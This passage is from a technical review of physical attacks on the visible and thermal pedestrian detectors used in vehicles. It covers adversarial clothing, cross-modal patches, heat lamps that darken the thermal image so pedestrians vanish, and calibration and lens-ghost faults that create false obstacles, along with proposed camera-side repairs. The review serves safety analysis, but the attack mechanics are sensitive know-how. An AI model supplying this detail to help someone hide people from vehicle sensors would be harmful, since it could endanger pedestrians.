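Their simulation could not have shown otherwise, because it leaves out reflected radiation. In the simulation, a ceramic with an emissivity of 0.90 is always six times as bright as aluminium with an emissivity of 0.15, even on a cold car, where the real contrast could be close to nothing. The simulated snow scenes therefore provide little evidence about real snow. Better evidence would come from thermal photographs of the two materials side by side on a parked car, taken on a frosty morning and again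 after a drive.

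## Clothing that hides from visible and thermal cameras at once

A vehicle with a thermal camera normally has visible-light cameras too, so a pedestrian who disappears from the thermal image may still be obvious in the colour one. Whether the vehicle detects that person depends on how its software combines the two images.

### Four ways to combine two cameras

Early fusion stacks the two images into one with four channels, three for colour and one for heat, and a single network processes the result. In middle fusion, each image passes through its own first layers, and the network then merges the resulting features. Late fusion runs two complete detectors and merges their boxes and scores. The remaining option is to run two independent detectors and let other software decide what to do when only one of them finds a person.

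Researchers don't use names for fusion methods consistently. In *Multispectral Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) use "late fusion" to mean joining high-level features inside one network. In *Illumination-aware Faster R-CNN for Robust Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) call stacking the images "input fusion" and use "early fusion" only for merging after the first block of layers.

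*Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) compared the designs on street images from South Korea. The table shows the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Visible only | 14.56% | 27.42% |
| Thermal only | 24.59% | 7.76% |
| Early fusion | 26.30% | 6.61% |
| Middle fusion | 17.55% | 9.30% |
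| Late fusion | 9.93% | 5.41% |

Late fusion did best both by day and by night. Its rule treats the two detectors as independent witnesses. If one gives a person a score of a and the other a score of b, and the software has no prior reason to expect a person or an empty street, the combined score is

s = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 combine to 0.90 because agreement between the cameras is stronger evidence than either score alone. If the thermal detector draws no box, the visible detector's box keeps its own score.

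### Why fooling one camera is rarely enough

Printed colours barely affect a thermal image. Insulation and metal film, which do alter it, show up in a colour photograph, but not as a pattern computed to fool a visible-light detector. A person wearing a pattern designed for one camera should therefore remain detectable by the other, so engineers expected fused detectors, which combine both cameras, to resist attack.

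Kim, Yu and Ro (2023), in *Multispectral Invisible Coating*, measured this resistance in simulation. They attacked a middle-fusion detector that had an average precision of 94.4 per cent on their own images. A pattern for the visible camera lowered that to 83.2 per cent, one for the thermal camera lowered it to 80.9 per cent, and one for both lowered it to 12.1 per cent. The combined attack therefore reduced precision by 82 percentage points, compared with about 25 for the two separate attacks added together. On street images taken from a car, the corresponding reductions were 57 and 19 points. The detector could largely rely on one camera when the other failed, which the combined attack prevented.

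Some ways of merging detections from visible and thermal cameras let an attacker evade detection by fooling only one camera. *Strip-Fusion* (Kanu-Asiegbu et al., 2026) describes a final step that pairs overlapping boxes from the two cameras and averages their scores. This step is meant to suppress detections on which the cameras disagree, so a box from only one camera is discarded.

Even the late-fusion rule above can fail if a thermal pattern lowers the thermal detector's score without removing the box. Suppose the visible detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.85 and the thermal detector gives 0.1. If the software keeps the weak thermal box, the combined score is 0.39, and a threshold of 0.6 would discard the pedestrian. If the thermal detector had found nothing, the score would have stayed at 0.85. Keeping the higher of the two scores avoids this problem. In Chen, Shi and colleagues'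 tests, that simpler rule missed 13.25 per cent of pedestrians by day and 6.42 per cent at night, somewhat more than their own rule but fewer than middle fusion.

### Earlier attacks on both cameras

In 2022, researchers at the Korean institute KAIST placed a printed patch for the visible camera beside a metallic one for the thermal camera. As Kim and colleagues point out, this doubles the area needed, and the metal made the patch cumbersome. In their simulations, the pair lowered average precision by 30.6 points at the same total size as their own design, and by 80.9 points at four times that area.

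They instead covered a printed pattern with transparent, low-emissivity film, so that the visible and thermal patterns could occupy the same place. They had a full suit made this way and filmed it in 30 videos, with the wearer turning at 6.5 metres and standing at distances of 6 to 12 metres. The suit worked from several sides, but the film makes the printed pattern fainter. It lets through only about 70 per cent of visible light, and light crosses it twice, once to reach the print and again on its way to the camera, so only about half remains (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

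Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, used shape to fool both detectors because visible and thermal cameras both record it. Their patch looks plain white to a visible camera and cool to a thermal one, with the same outline in both images, and the program optimises only that outline. It rates each candidate by its effect on whichever detector it fools less. When the researchers added the two effects instead, the search could favour shapes that thoroughly fooled only one detector, and success against both at once fell from 73.33 to 50.83 per cent. Ordinary shapes of the same size in the same place succeeded only 5.23 per cent of the time.

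In physical tests, the patch fooled both detectors in 73.5 per cent of frames from directly in front at 4 metres. The rate fell to 46.5 per cent at 30 degrees to the side, and to 57 per cent from the front outdoors.

### The Tsinghua clothing of 2026

In May 2026 the Tsinghua group described a shirt and trousers meant to hide the wearer from visible and thermal cameras on every side. Zhu and colleagues presented the work at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. The clothing is separate from the group's thermal-only coat of the same year, but the group used a similar method to build the digital models of body and garment.

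Each spot on the clothing is either printed fabric or thin metal film. Fabric can have any printable colour, but its warmth comes from the wearer. Film has a fixed metallic colour and a different apparent temperature. The two patterns never overlap, so nothing dims the print, but every spot given to the thermal pattern is lost to the visible one. The program describes a spot as

X = p × (printed colour, warmth of fabric) + (1 − p) × (colour of film, apparent temperature of film)

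where p is 1 for fabric and 0 for film.

The usual way to handle such an either-or choice is to let p take any value between 0 and 1 and round it at the end, but the program then tunes its colours to spots that are part fabric and part film, which nobody can make. Zhu and colleagues therefore had the program fix the material of a random selection of spots at each step and adjust only their colours. For the other spots, it fixed the colour and adjusted p. The selection changed at each step, so over many steps the program adjusted both the colour and the material of every spot.

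In simulation, the finished patterns succeeded 98.8 to 100 per cent of the time against the detectors they were computed for. Without the random selection, success ranged from 46.4 to 88.4 per cent. An established method for mixing fixed choices with adjustable values reached 86.8 to 96.8 per cent on the same task, so the group's search method accounts for only part of the result. Modelling the wearer from all sides probably mattered at least as much. The three earlier attacks described above reached at most 37.2 per cent when viewed from every direction in this simulation, though two of them were flat patches designed to face the camera.

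For the physical test, a phone and a thermal camera simultaneously filmed five volunteers in groups of two to four. Some wore the computed clothing, some wore ordinary clothes or clothing with a random pattern of the same two materials, and some held the unified patch. Filming them together made the comparison fairer, because people in the same scene face the same light and weather. The team recorded 116 videos, indoors and outdoors, from all angles and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. From these 87 minutes of film, they took one pair of images per second, or 5,220 pairs in all.

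The table shows how often each detector missed a person at a confidence threshold of 0.6. The final column estimates how many people the computed clothing hid, out of those the detector would otherwise have found.

| Detector | Computed clothing | Unified patch | Random pattern | Ordinary clothing | Hidden by the clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 73.5% | 33.4% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 69% |
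| Middle fusion | 76.5% | 33.3% | 21.5% | 19.6% | 71% |
| Late fusion | 79.2% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 75% |
| Independent, visible | 61.2% | 21.0% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 57% |
| Independent, thermal | 64.4% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 11.6% | 60% |

The detectors missed people in ordinary clothes in 9 to 20 per cent of cases, so the figures in the second column overstate the pattern's effect. With early fusion, for example, the detector missed about 15 of every 100 people in ordinary clothes and between 73 and 74 in the computed clothing. Assuming it would also have missed those 15 in the computed clothing, the pattern hid about 58 of the other 85, or 69 per cent.

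In simulation, the same detectors missed a person in plain clothing at most 0.4 per cent of the time. The real scenes were harder, perhaps because members of a group sometimes blocked one another. The phone and the thermal camera also viewed the scene from slightly different positions. That could have caused errors in the fused detectors, which rely on the two images lining up, and would fit their higher miss rates for ordinary clothing.

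The random pattern was no better than ordinary clothes against four of the five detectors and only 2 points better against middle fusion, so nearly all of the effect came from the computed arrangement of fabric and film. With the thermal-only coat, by contrast, random squares had roughly tripled the miss rate.

The three fused detectors in the table come from Chen, Shi and colleagues and use an older network, Faster R-CNN, whereas the two independent detectors use YOLOv11. The independent pair's lower rates could be due to the newer network, so the table doesn't show that independent detectors are the safest design. A fair comparison would use the same network in all four designs.

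The figures for the independent pair also describe each camera separately. A car that brakes when either detector finds a person fails only when both miss. The two rates imply that both missed in between 25.6 and 61.2 per cent of the images. If the detectors' misses were unrelated, the figure would be about 39 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for ordinary clothes. The true figure is probably higher, because the same distance or posture can make a person hard for both detectors to find. A car that required both detectors to agree would do worse, missing the wearer at least 64.4 per cent of the time.

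The tests ended at nightfall, so they did not cover full darkness, when the clothing would have to rely mostly on the thermal part of its pattern. The maximum test distance was 15 metres, which is enough for a car to stop from about 41 km/h on a dry road under the braking assumptions used earlier. The success rates are averages over all distances, so they do not show how well the clothing worked at the far end of that range. The tests did not include a moving vehicle, lidar or radar. The success rate remained at 70 per cent or more against eight standard defences.

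*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing*, the heated T-shirt mentioned earlier, appears to do better, with a success rate above 80 per cent in physical tests. That rate counts only people whom the detector had found without the pattern, so it is best compared with the Tsinghua clothing's 57 and 60 per cent in the last two rows of the table. The tests also used only separate visible and thermal detectors, and the pattern is on only one side of the shirt. In simulation on one set of colour photographs, the visible pattern succeeded only 38.4 to 54.4 per cent of the time, which suggests that the physical test was fairly easy.

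### Transfer between fusion designs

An outsider is unlikely to know which detector design a carmaker uses. To see how much this matters, Zhu and colleagues computed patterns for each of their four main targets and tested them on the others in simulation. They also tested them on four detectors they had not used to compute any pattern, shown in the lower half of the table. Each column after the first gives one pattern's success rates.

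| Detector tested | Computed on early fusion | Computed on middle fusion | Computed on late fusion | Computed on YOLOv11 pair | Computed on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 100.0% | 81.8% | 92.8% | 61.0% | 99.8% |
| Middle fusion | 99.0% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 86.4% | 100.0% |
| Late fusion | 11.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 38.2% | 99.4% |
| YOLOv11 pair | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
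| RPN-E (early) | 95.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| AR-CNN (middle) | 67.8% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 42.0% | 76.4% |
| RPN-L (late) | 96.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% | 78.6% | 97.4% |
| Deformable DETR pair | 48.6% | 70.6% | 91.8% | 70.4% | 99.0% |

The patterns computed on fused detectors had success rates of 1 per cent or less against the YOLOv11 pair, and the early-fusion pattern reached only 11.2 per cent against late fusion. A pattern can defeat a network that mixes the two images at the start without defeating either camera's detector on its own, and late fusion needs only one good detection. The late-fusion pattern, which had to defeat both detectors separately, worked more than 90 per cent of the time against early and middle fusion.

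The late-fusion pattern's failure against YOLOv11 probably has more to do with that network than with processing the two cameras separately. The Deformable DETR pair are also independent detectors, and the same pattern hid people from them 91.8 per cent of the time. The label "late fusion" may also cover two different designs. RPN-L comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, whose late fusion merges features inside one network, and the early-fusion pattern succeeded against it 96.2 per cent of the time.

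Computing one pattern on all four targets raised success against the YOLOv11 pair from about 1 to 96.2 per cent. This gain doesn't show transfer, because the YOLOv11 pair was one of those four targets. The lower half of the table is the proper test of transfer. There, the combined pattern averaged 91.9 per cent, only about 4 points more than the late-fusion pattern, which was computed on one target and averaged 87.8 per cent.

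The table also lacks a control showing how often the four unfamiliar detectors missed people in clothing with a random pattern. Every pattern succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time against RPN-E, whose design dates from 2016, so that detector may be easy to disrupt with almost any busy pattern. Even the combined pattern succeeded only 76.4 per cent of the time against AR-CNN.

In September 2026, *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on newer fused detectors. The tests were entirely simulated and used images of vehicles and pedestrians, some of them taken from the air. Against the fused detector COMO, the colour-based *CDUPatch* succeeded 24.29 to 54.54 per cent of the time, depending on the set of images, while the paper's own attack, CamoShift, succeeded 57.32 to 65.84 per cent of the time. CamoShift also transferred fairly well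 to unfamiliar detectors. A pattern computed on YOLOv8 succeeded 90.61 per cent of the time against one fused detector and 59.26 per cent against COMO.

CamoShift combines a patch with a digital change to the thermal image that no garment or sticker can reproduce. The program cuts the target out of the thermal image, fills the gap with background and pastes the target back a short distance away, so that its position no longer matches in the visible and thermal images. In one set of tests, a patch disguised as a natural surface succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time without the shift and 60.2 per cent with it. The team justifies the shift as a model of the mismatch that arises in moving scenes when two cameras have different exposure times or frame rates. If a mismatch of that size occurs on the road, a detector that fuses the two images could miss people even when nobody is attacking it.

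## Heat lamps that make other people vanish from the image

In every hiding attack described so far, the hidden person or car carries the pattern. But a hot object elsewhere in the scene can also hide a pedestrian in ordinary clothes who has no part in the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues demonstrated this with a heat lamp in work presented at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. The lamp radiates in the infrared, so neither a driver nor the pedestrian would notice it.

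The lamp disrupts the camera's own processing before the image reaches the detector, so it doesn't need a computed pattern. Sara Rampazzi, who leads the research group, says in the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) that "everything that we discovered is internal to the sensor." The attacker needs no access to the vehicle or its detector, but must know how the camera processes images. Aaryan and Zhou note that the attack requires more knowledge of the camera than a bulb board or a patch does, but less control over the scene.

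### How one hot object dims everything else

A thermal camera changes its raw readings in two main steps before a detector receives them. The first, calibration, compensates for drift in the pixels. The camera stores a separate correction for every pixel and updates it every few minutes. Without these corrections, a uniform wall would look grainy.

Some cameras briefly close a shutter so that every pixel faces the same temperature, and treat any differences between the pixels' readings as errors. Teledyne FLIR's *Boson+ Thermal Imaging Core Product Datasheet* (2025) lists this as taking less than a second. A car at 40 km/h travels up to 11 metres in that time. Carmakers tend to prefer cameras that estimate the errors from the moving scene, because these never interrupt the picture.

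The second step, equalisation, reduces the corrected readings to 256 shades of grey. The simplest method is a linear scale, which spreads the shades evenly between the coldest and hottest pixels:

shade = 255 × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

Here I is a pixel's raw value, and I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest raw values in the image. Suppose the raw values in a street scene run from 6,500 to 7,500, with a pedestrian at 7,200 and the road behind them at 6,900. The pedestrian's shade is about 178 and the road's is 102. If a lamp then raises the highest value to 16,000, near the top of a 14-bit scale, the pedestrian's shade drops to about 19 and the road's to about 11, even though neither has changed temperature.

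| Hottest object in view | Highest raw value | Pedestrian's shade | Road's shade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 7,500 | 178 | 102 | 76 |
| Object at about 80 °C | 9,500 | 60 | 34 | 26 |
| Heat lamp | 16,000 | 19 | 11 | 8 |

The raw values for people and for the 80 °C object are typical of Bhupathiraju and colleagues' measurements. In their data, a rise of 6 °C near skin temperature adds about 500 to the raw value. In the example, each shade of grey therefore covers about 0.05 °C without the lamp and 0.45 °C with it. The pedestrian becomes a dark figure on a slightly darker road and loses much of its internal detail.

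Laboratory measurements came close to this formula. With the InfiRay T2S, one of three cameras in the study, the lamp lowered a pedestrian's brightness by up to 91 per cent, compared with 89 per cent in the example (from 178 to 19). The dimming levelled off as the lamp got hotter, probably because the sensor had reached its maximum reading. Dimming was weaker when the lamp was farther away but was still 50 per cent at the greatest distance tested. The pedestrian's position made no difference, because a linear scale applies to the whole image.

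### Whether real cameras use a linear scale

A linear scale wastes most of its shades when one object is much hotter than everything else. On the linear scale in the table, 89 per cent of the range lies above the hottest ordinary object and is useful only for showing the lamp. Many cameras therefore use some form of histogram equalisation, which gives more shades to raw values that many pixels share. In an example from Teledyne FLIR, a sky that fills 60 per cent of the image receives 60 per cent of the shades. At the same rate, a lamp that fills 1 per cent would receive only two or three.

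Plateau equalisation is a common variant that limits how many pixels count towards any one raw value, so that a large sky or road doesn't take up too many shades. Bhupathiraju and colleagues argue that it becomes linear in varied scenes, where no raw value is common enough to reach the limit. They found that no raw value reached a limit of 2,500 pixels in 19 per cent of the images in FLIR's street dataset, or a limit of 3,500 in 32 per cent.

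Teledyne FLIR's description casts doubt on this explanation. If no raw value reaches the limit, nothing is cut off and the result should be ordinary histogram equalisation, which isn't linear. FLIR's support note *Why does a thermal image suddenly turn bright or dark* even suggests raising the limit so that the image changes less when new objects appear. The lamp clearly dimmed pedestrians in the tests, whatever the reason, but the share of images below the limit may be a poor guide to how often this would happen on the road.

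Teledyne FLIR warns that purely non-linear processing can leave almost no contrast between a person and a much cooler wall behind them, so the Boson+ makes its scale 20 per cent linear by default.

### Tests with real pedestrians

The researchers tested the T2S, the FLIR Boson (an earlier model than the Boson+) and the FPV XK-C130. They ran the images through YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, all fine-tuned on thermal street images. In the first outdoor test, a pedestrian crossed 5 to 12 metres in front of a stationary camera at night. Without the lamp, the detectors found the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time, so the lamp caused almost all the misses in the table below.

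The team then mounted the cameras on a small ground robot and on a car, and drove towards a pedestrian standing beside the road. The table gives the share of images in which the detectors missed the pedestrian while the lamp was on. Ranges show how the result varied with the detector or the speed.

| Camera | Stationary, at night | Robot at 5 and 10 km/h | Car at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | 90–100% | 100% |
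| InfiRay T2S | 100% | 94–100% | 93–100% |
| FPV XK-C130 | at least 54% | 48–56% | 43–78% |

The car approached from 50 metres away. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a car at 40 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, so the test covered the whole distance in which it could have braked. The lamp has therefore been tested more thoroughly against a moving vehicle than the clothing has, although the car's brakes weren't connected to the detectors.

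For the night test, the researchers adjusted the Boson's plateau limit by hand to produce linear behaviour, and they describe the later Boson tests as repeats or extensions of the same experiment. The Boson's 100 per cent therefore shows how completely a pedestrian can disappear when the camera behaves this way, but not how a Boson with factory settings would perform. The paper mentions no such adjustment to the T2S, so its results are better evidence about an unmodified camera.

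The XK-C130 resisted the lamp best, possibly because it uses a proprietary method of equalisation. Even so, with this camera at night, Faster R-CNN detected the pedestrian in only 46 per cent of images at 5 metres and 26 per cent at 12 metres.

For the car test, the conference slides by Bhupathiraju and colleagues give a miss rate of 73 per cent for the T2S, but the lowest figure in the paper is 93 per cent. The tests covered only a few people, because the researchers themselves were the pedestrians. Neither point changes the main finding, because the difference between lamp on and lamp off was so large.

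In a daytime repeat of the crossing test, all three detectors again missed the pedestrian every time with the Boson and T2S cameras. Unlike an insulated coat, a lamp also works in hot weather, because it is still far hotter than its surroundings.

### Simulations on street images

The researchers also added recordings of the lamp to raw images from FLIR's street dataset and converted every attacked image with a linear scale. Faster R-CNN's average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.73 to below 0.1. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 also fell below 0.1, but from only 0.35 and 0.30, so the Faster R-CNN result is the most informative.

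The paper's abstract reports a 50 per cent drop in pedestrian detection, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. Faster R-CNN lost at least 0.63, or 86 per cent of its original score, and YOLOv8 lost at least two-thirds. The abstract therefore seems to understate the simulated effect, although the simulation was a worst case because it converted every image linearly.

Two other methods of equalisation also failed to protect pedestrians. CLAHE adjusts contrast separately in each part of the image, so a hot object mainly affects its own surroundings. With the lamp near the targets, the detectors missed 66 to 81 per cent of pedestrians and 31 to 46 per cent of cars. BBHE splits the image's raw values into a darker and a brighter group and equalises each separately. With this method, the detectors missed 72 to 87 per cent of pedestrians and 51 to 65 per cent of cars. These figures probably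 include some people the weaker detectors would have missed even without the lamp.

Cars were harder to hide than people with every method. The detectors were better at finding them to begin with, and a car is large enough to span several parts of an image, which the lamp affects differently. YOLOv8's ability to find cars declined more gradually than the other detectors' as the lamp got hotter. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest this is because its original training included images with altered brightness and contrast. If so, training detectors on such images is a possible defence.

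### When a colour camera is also available

The lamp doesn't affect a colour camera, so a fused detector still receives a normal colour image. To see how much this helps, the team tested two fused detectors in simulation: an early-fusion version of Faster R-CNN, and DAMSDet, a middle-fusion detector that selects which camera's features to use for each object. Without the lamp, both scored at least 0.94 for pedestrians and 0.98 for cars.

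| Fused detector | Loss for pedestrians | Loss for cars | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| DAMSDet | 0.31 | 0.18 | about 0.25 |

The abstract reports a drop of 45 per cent for fusion models, but the loss for pedestrians is much larger. The paper doesn't explain the 45 per cent figure. It is probably the average of Faster R-CNN's losses for the two classes, which is exactly 0.45. If so, the abstract describes only the worse of the two fused detectors.

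The software released with the paper gives pedestrian scores under attack of 0.24 for Faster R-CNN and 0.55 for DAMSDet, while subtracting the losses in the table from 0.94 gives 0.14 and 0.63. Faster R-CNN scores much lower either way, but the exact size of the gap between the two detectors is uncertain.

Faster R-CNN's drop in performance is striking because the pedestrians were as visible as ever in the colour images. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, a pattern that fooled only the thermal camera lowered a fused detector's score by about 14 percentage points. A likely reason for the difference is that a pattern changes only the area around its wearer, while the lamp darkens the whole thermal image, which an early-fusion network can't simply ignore. The researchers suggest that detection fell more for pedestrians than for cars because pedestrians normally stand out better in the thermal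 image than in the colour one.

The study didn't test late fusion or a pair of independent detectors. In those designs, the lamp wouldn't affect the visible-light detector, which should still detect a well-lit pedestrian but would help much less on an unlit road.

### False obstacles

A heat source can also make a detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, for example by disrupting the camera's calibration. Software that uses the moving scene to correct sensor drift assumes that a lasting difference between pixels is a sensor error. If a hot object stays in one part of the image long enough, the software overcorrects those pixels. After the object leaves, they look too dark until the next calibration. If the dark patch has a human outline, a detector may mistake it for a person.

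Teledyne FLIR's datasheet for its Boson+ camera describes a similar fault. If the user recalibrates the camera against an uneven scene instead of a uniform surface, the scene will be "burned in" to the correction map. A closed shutter should prevent this by blocking the sensor's view. Raytron's shutterless camera could have the same weakness, but the study didn't test it.

With the car moving at 40 km/h, the detectors reported the false pedestrian in at least 91.8 per cent of images from the T2S, 83.6 per cent from the XK-C130 and 55.1 per cent from the Boson. The 91 per cent in the abstract is therefore the T2S result. In their slides, Bhupathiraju and colleagues class the T2S as a camera for robots and the Boson as the automotive one, so the Boson's 55 per cent is more relevant to cars.

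Fused detectors were somewhat harder to fool in simulation. The false pedestrian fooled DAMSDet at most 56.4 per cent of the time and the fused Faster R-CNN 69.7 per cent. The patch stays in the same place in the image at the same size, whereas a real pedestrian looks larger as the car approaches. Software that follows objects from frame to frame could use this difference to reject the patch.

Reflections inside a thermal camera's lens can also create a false obstacle. A very hot object leaves a faint copy of itself, or ghost, on the opposite side of the image. This ghost keeps the object's shape, whereas ghosts in ordinary cameras take the shape of the lens opening.

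In simulation, ghosts fooled DAMSDet up to 98.0 per cent of the time and the fused Faster R-CNN up to 91.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that DAMSDet is especially vulnerable because it prioritises thermal features, on the assumption that the colour camera captures little in poor light. The attack was much weaker on a moving vehicle, where only the Boson produced ghosts strong enough to matter, and only at very close range. With the robot moving at 2.5 km/h, Faster R-CNN reported a pedestrian in 76 per cent of images and the two YOLO detectors in 28 and 24 per cent. Lens ghosts are therefore a much smaller danger on the road than calibration errors.

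### Ordinary hot objects

These faults can also happen by accident. Bhupathiraju and colleagues write that direct sunlight, vehicle tailpipes and motorcycle exhausts could cause calibration errors. They add that a large hot surface, such as an exhaust manifold, could have the same effect as their small lamp from farther away. On the linear scale in the first table, an object at 80 °C cuts the contrast between pedestrian and road by two-thirds.

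Camera makers know that a new object can change the whole image. FLIR's conversion to 8 bits constantly adjusts to the scene, and the company advises users to slow the adjustment if sudden changes in brightness cause problems. By default, the Boson+ limits how quickly its conversion can change. This prevents a sudden flash, but the background will still darken gradually if a hot object stays in view.

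The study didn't measure how often ordinary hot objects cause a detector to miss a pedestrian. Developers could measure this without staging an attack, using recordings from thermal cameras on existing vehicles. They could compare detection rates for pedestrians at similar distances with and without a hot exhaust in view. If the difference were large, the fault would be a safety problem even if nobody used a lamp against a car.

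### Repairs inside the camera

The researchers designed a repair for each fault. To correct the dimming, their software looks for the sharp spike that a hot source adds to the distribution of raw values and ignores it when setting the scale. In the earlier example, this would return the top of the scale to 7,500 and the pedestrian to a shade of 178, while the lamp would appear white.

The team tested the repair on images of a pedestrian standing beside the lamp, 100 at each of four distances. Faster R-CNN detected the pedestrian in 96.3 per cent of images at 20 metres, 98.1 per cent at 15 metres and all of them at 10 and 5 metres. According to the slides, the detection rate without the repair was zero. On 565 street images that contained only harmless heat sources, the repaired processing produced almost the same picture as normal processing, with a similarity score of 0.96 out of 1.

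According to the paper's introduction, the repair cuts the loss of mean average precision from 50 to 4 per cent. The detailed results give detection rates instead, and the 4 per cent may be the share of pedestrians still missed at 20 metres. Those results cover only one detector and one person standing still, a much narrower test than the introduction suggests. The researchers didn't test the repair at 40 km/h, where the lamp had been very effective.

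A simpler version of this repair already exists. *Thermal Chameleon* (2024) describes earlier conversion methods that ignore the coldest and hottest 1 per cent of pixels when setting the scale. FLIR offers a similar setting, "outlier cut", to stop unusually hot or cold objects from dominating the image. The Boson+ datasheet gives the factory default as 0 per cent, which means that no pixels are ignored.

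A fixed cut also has drawbacks. On a 640 × 512 sensor, 2 per cent of the image is about 6,500 pixels, many more than a pedestrian covers at braking distance. On a cold, empty road, the pedestrian might be among the hottest objects in view and turn uniformly white, still visible but with no detail inside their outline. A hot object that filled more than 2 per cent of the image would still stretch the scale. The researchers' method might avoid both problems by looking for a spike, but they didn't compare it with the existing setting.

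For calibration errors, the repair stops updating the correction for any pixel whose correction keeps rising for too long, and resumes once it falls. In recordings from the Boson, this removed the false pedestrian every time and had little effect on a real pedestrian. When a person stood in front of the camera for five minutes, small body movements kept interrupting the rise, so updates paused for only 3.6 seconds in total. However, the time limit has to be set for each camera, and an attacker who knew it might try to stay below it.

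To remove ghosts, the software finds very hot areas and darkens the point on the opposite side of the image, where a ghost would appear. This also worked every time in the team's tests. People aren't hot enough to trigger the darkening, but if a pedestrian appeared opposite a hot exhaust in the image, the software might dim that person along with the ghost. The tests didn't cover this case.

The three repairs should be used together because fixing one fault can make another worse. For example, the lamp that dims pedestrians also dims ghosts, so a camera that no longer dims the scene will show ghosts more clearly. The team reports results for each repair separately, so it is unclear how well they work in combination.

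Most of these changes would have to come from camera makers, since their processing is proprietary. The researchers have reported the faults to the makers of the tested cameras, but according to the University of Florida, Rampazzi doesn't expect to hear back. Software that receives only the finished 8-bit image can do little about the dimming. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) notes that the original signal generally can't be recovered from such an image unless the conversion settings are known.

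A carmaker could avoid that limitation by taking the 16-bit signal, which the Boson+ can supply, and converting it with its own software. It could then add the fix for dimming without waiting for the camera maker. Calibration errors would remain, because the camera applies its corrections before it outputs the 16-bit signal.

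## Whether a missed detection leads to a collision

An undetected pedestrian is hit only if the detector keeps missing them until the car can no longer stop in time. Attack success rates from single images don't show whether that would happen. The outcome depends on how far away the person is, how long the misses last and what the vehicle's software does in the meantime.

The table compares one physical test from each of the five groups of experiments: the thermal-only coat and the two-camera clothing made by Zhu and colleagues, the universal cold patches of *Thermal Topology Collapse*, the stickers for real cars, and the heat lamp of Bhupathiraju and colleagues.

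| Test | Who is hidden | Who acts | Distance | Movement | Thermal camera | Confidence threshold | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal-only coat | Wearer | Wearer | 3–7 m | Wearer turns on the spot | FLIR T630sc, fixed | 0.7 | 77–80% |
| Universal cold patches | Wearer | Wearer | 4.8–8.4 m | No vehicle | InfiRay XL19V2, on a tripod | 0.5 | 93% |
| Car stickers | Parked car | Whoever applies them | 1–8 m in simulation | Car stationary | FLIR T560, on a tripod | 0.6 | 88–91% |
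| Two-camera clothing | Wearer | Wearer | 2–15 m | Wearers seen from all sides, no vehicle | FLIR T560, with a phone | 0.6 | 61–79% |
| Heat lamp | Anyone in view | Third party | Approach from 50 m | Car at 40 km/h | Three cameras used in autonomous systems | 0.25 or 0.7 | 43–100% |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks because they were measured differently. The cold patches' 93 per cent counts only people the detector had found without the patches, while the coat's figure includes people the detector would have missed anyway. The thresholds also differ. With the lamp on, two YOLO detectors missed every pedestrian in the images from two of the cameras at a threshold of 0.25, which is much harder to achieve than a miss at the coat's threshold of 0.7.

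### Test distances and stopping distances

A car travelling at v metres per second, with a delay of t seconds before it brakes at a deceleration of a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / (2a)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) stops in about 21 metres, travelling 6.9 metres during the delay and 13.8 metres while braking. The table also gives distances for a wet road, with braking at 4 metres per second squared.

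| Speed | Dry road | Wet road | Road-level thermal tests that reach the dry distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 13 m | Two-camera clothing, heat lamp, heat-blocking patch |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 31 m | Heat lamp, heat-blocking patch |
| 70 km/h | 37 m | 57 m | Heat lamp, heat-blocking patch |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 110 m | None |

Yong and colleagues tested the heat-blocking patch on a pedestrian at up to 45 metres. The lamp test covered the distances needed at 50 and 70 km/h, but the car was driving at 40 km/h. *CDUPatch* worked at up to 90 or 100 metres, but drones filmed it from above. The two-camera clothing was tested only to 20 metres, even in simulation.

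Most of the clothing results come from distances so short that detection hardly matters in ordinary town traffic. A car at 50 km/h that first detects someone 8 metres away covers nearly 7 metres before the brakes act and is still travelling at 48 km/h when it reaches the person. A pattern that works only within 8 metres therefore makes little difference at that speed, because the car should already have detected the wearer from farther away. The thermal-only coat is mainly a danger in car parks and very slow traffic, unless a sharper camera or a redesigned pattern extends its range.

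A pattern that works far away but fails close up, as Yong and colleagues' patch did, is more dangerous. A car at 70 km/h needs 37 metres to stop. If it gets its first usable detection of a pedestrian at 25 metres, it will hit them at about 46 km/h. The patch worked less well when the camera was moving, so it may be less effective against a car on the road.

Late detection can still reduce the speed of a collision. At 50 km/h, a car that detects a pedestrian at 15 metres instead of 21 can't stop in time, but it slows to about 32 km/h before impact.

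### Tracking over successive frames

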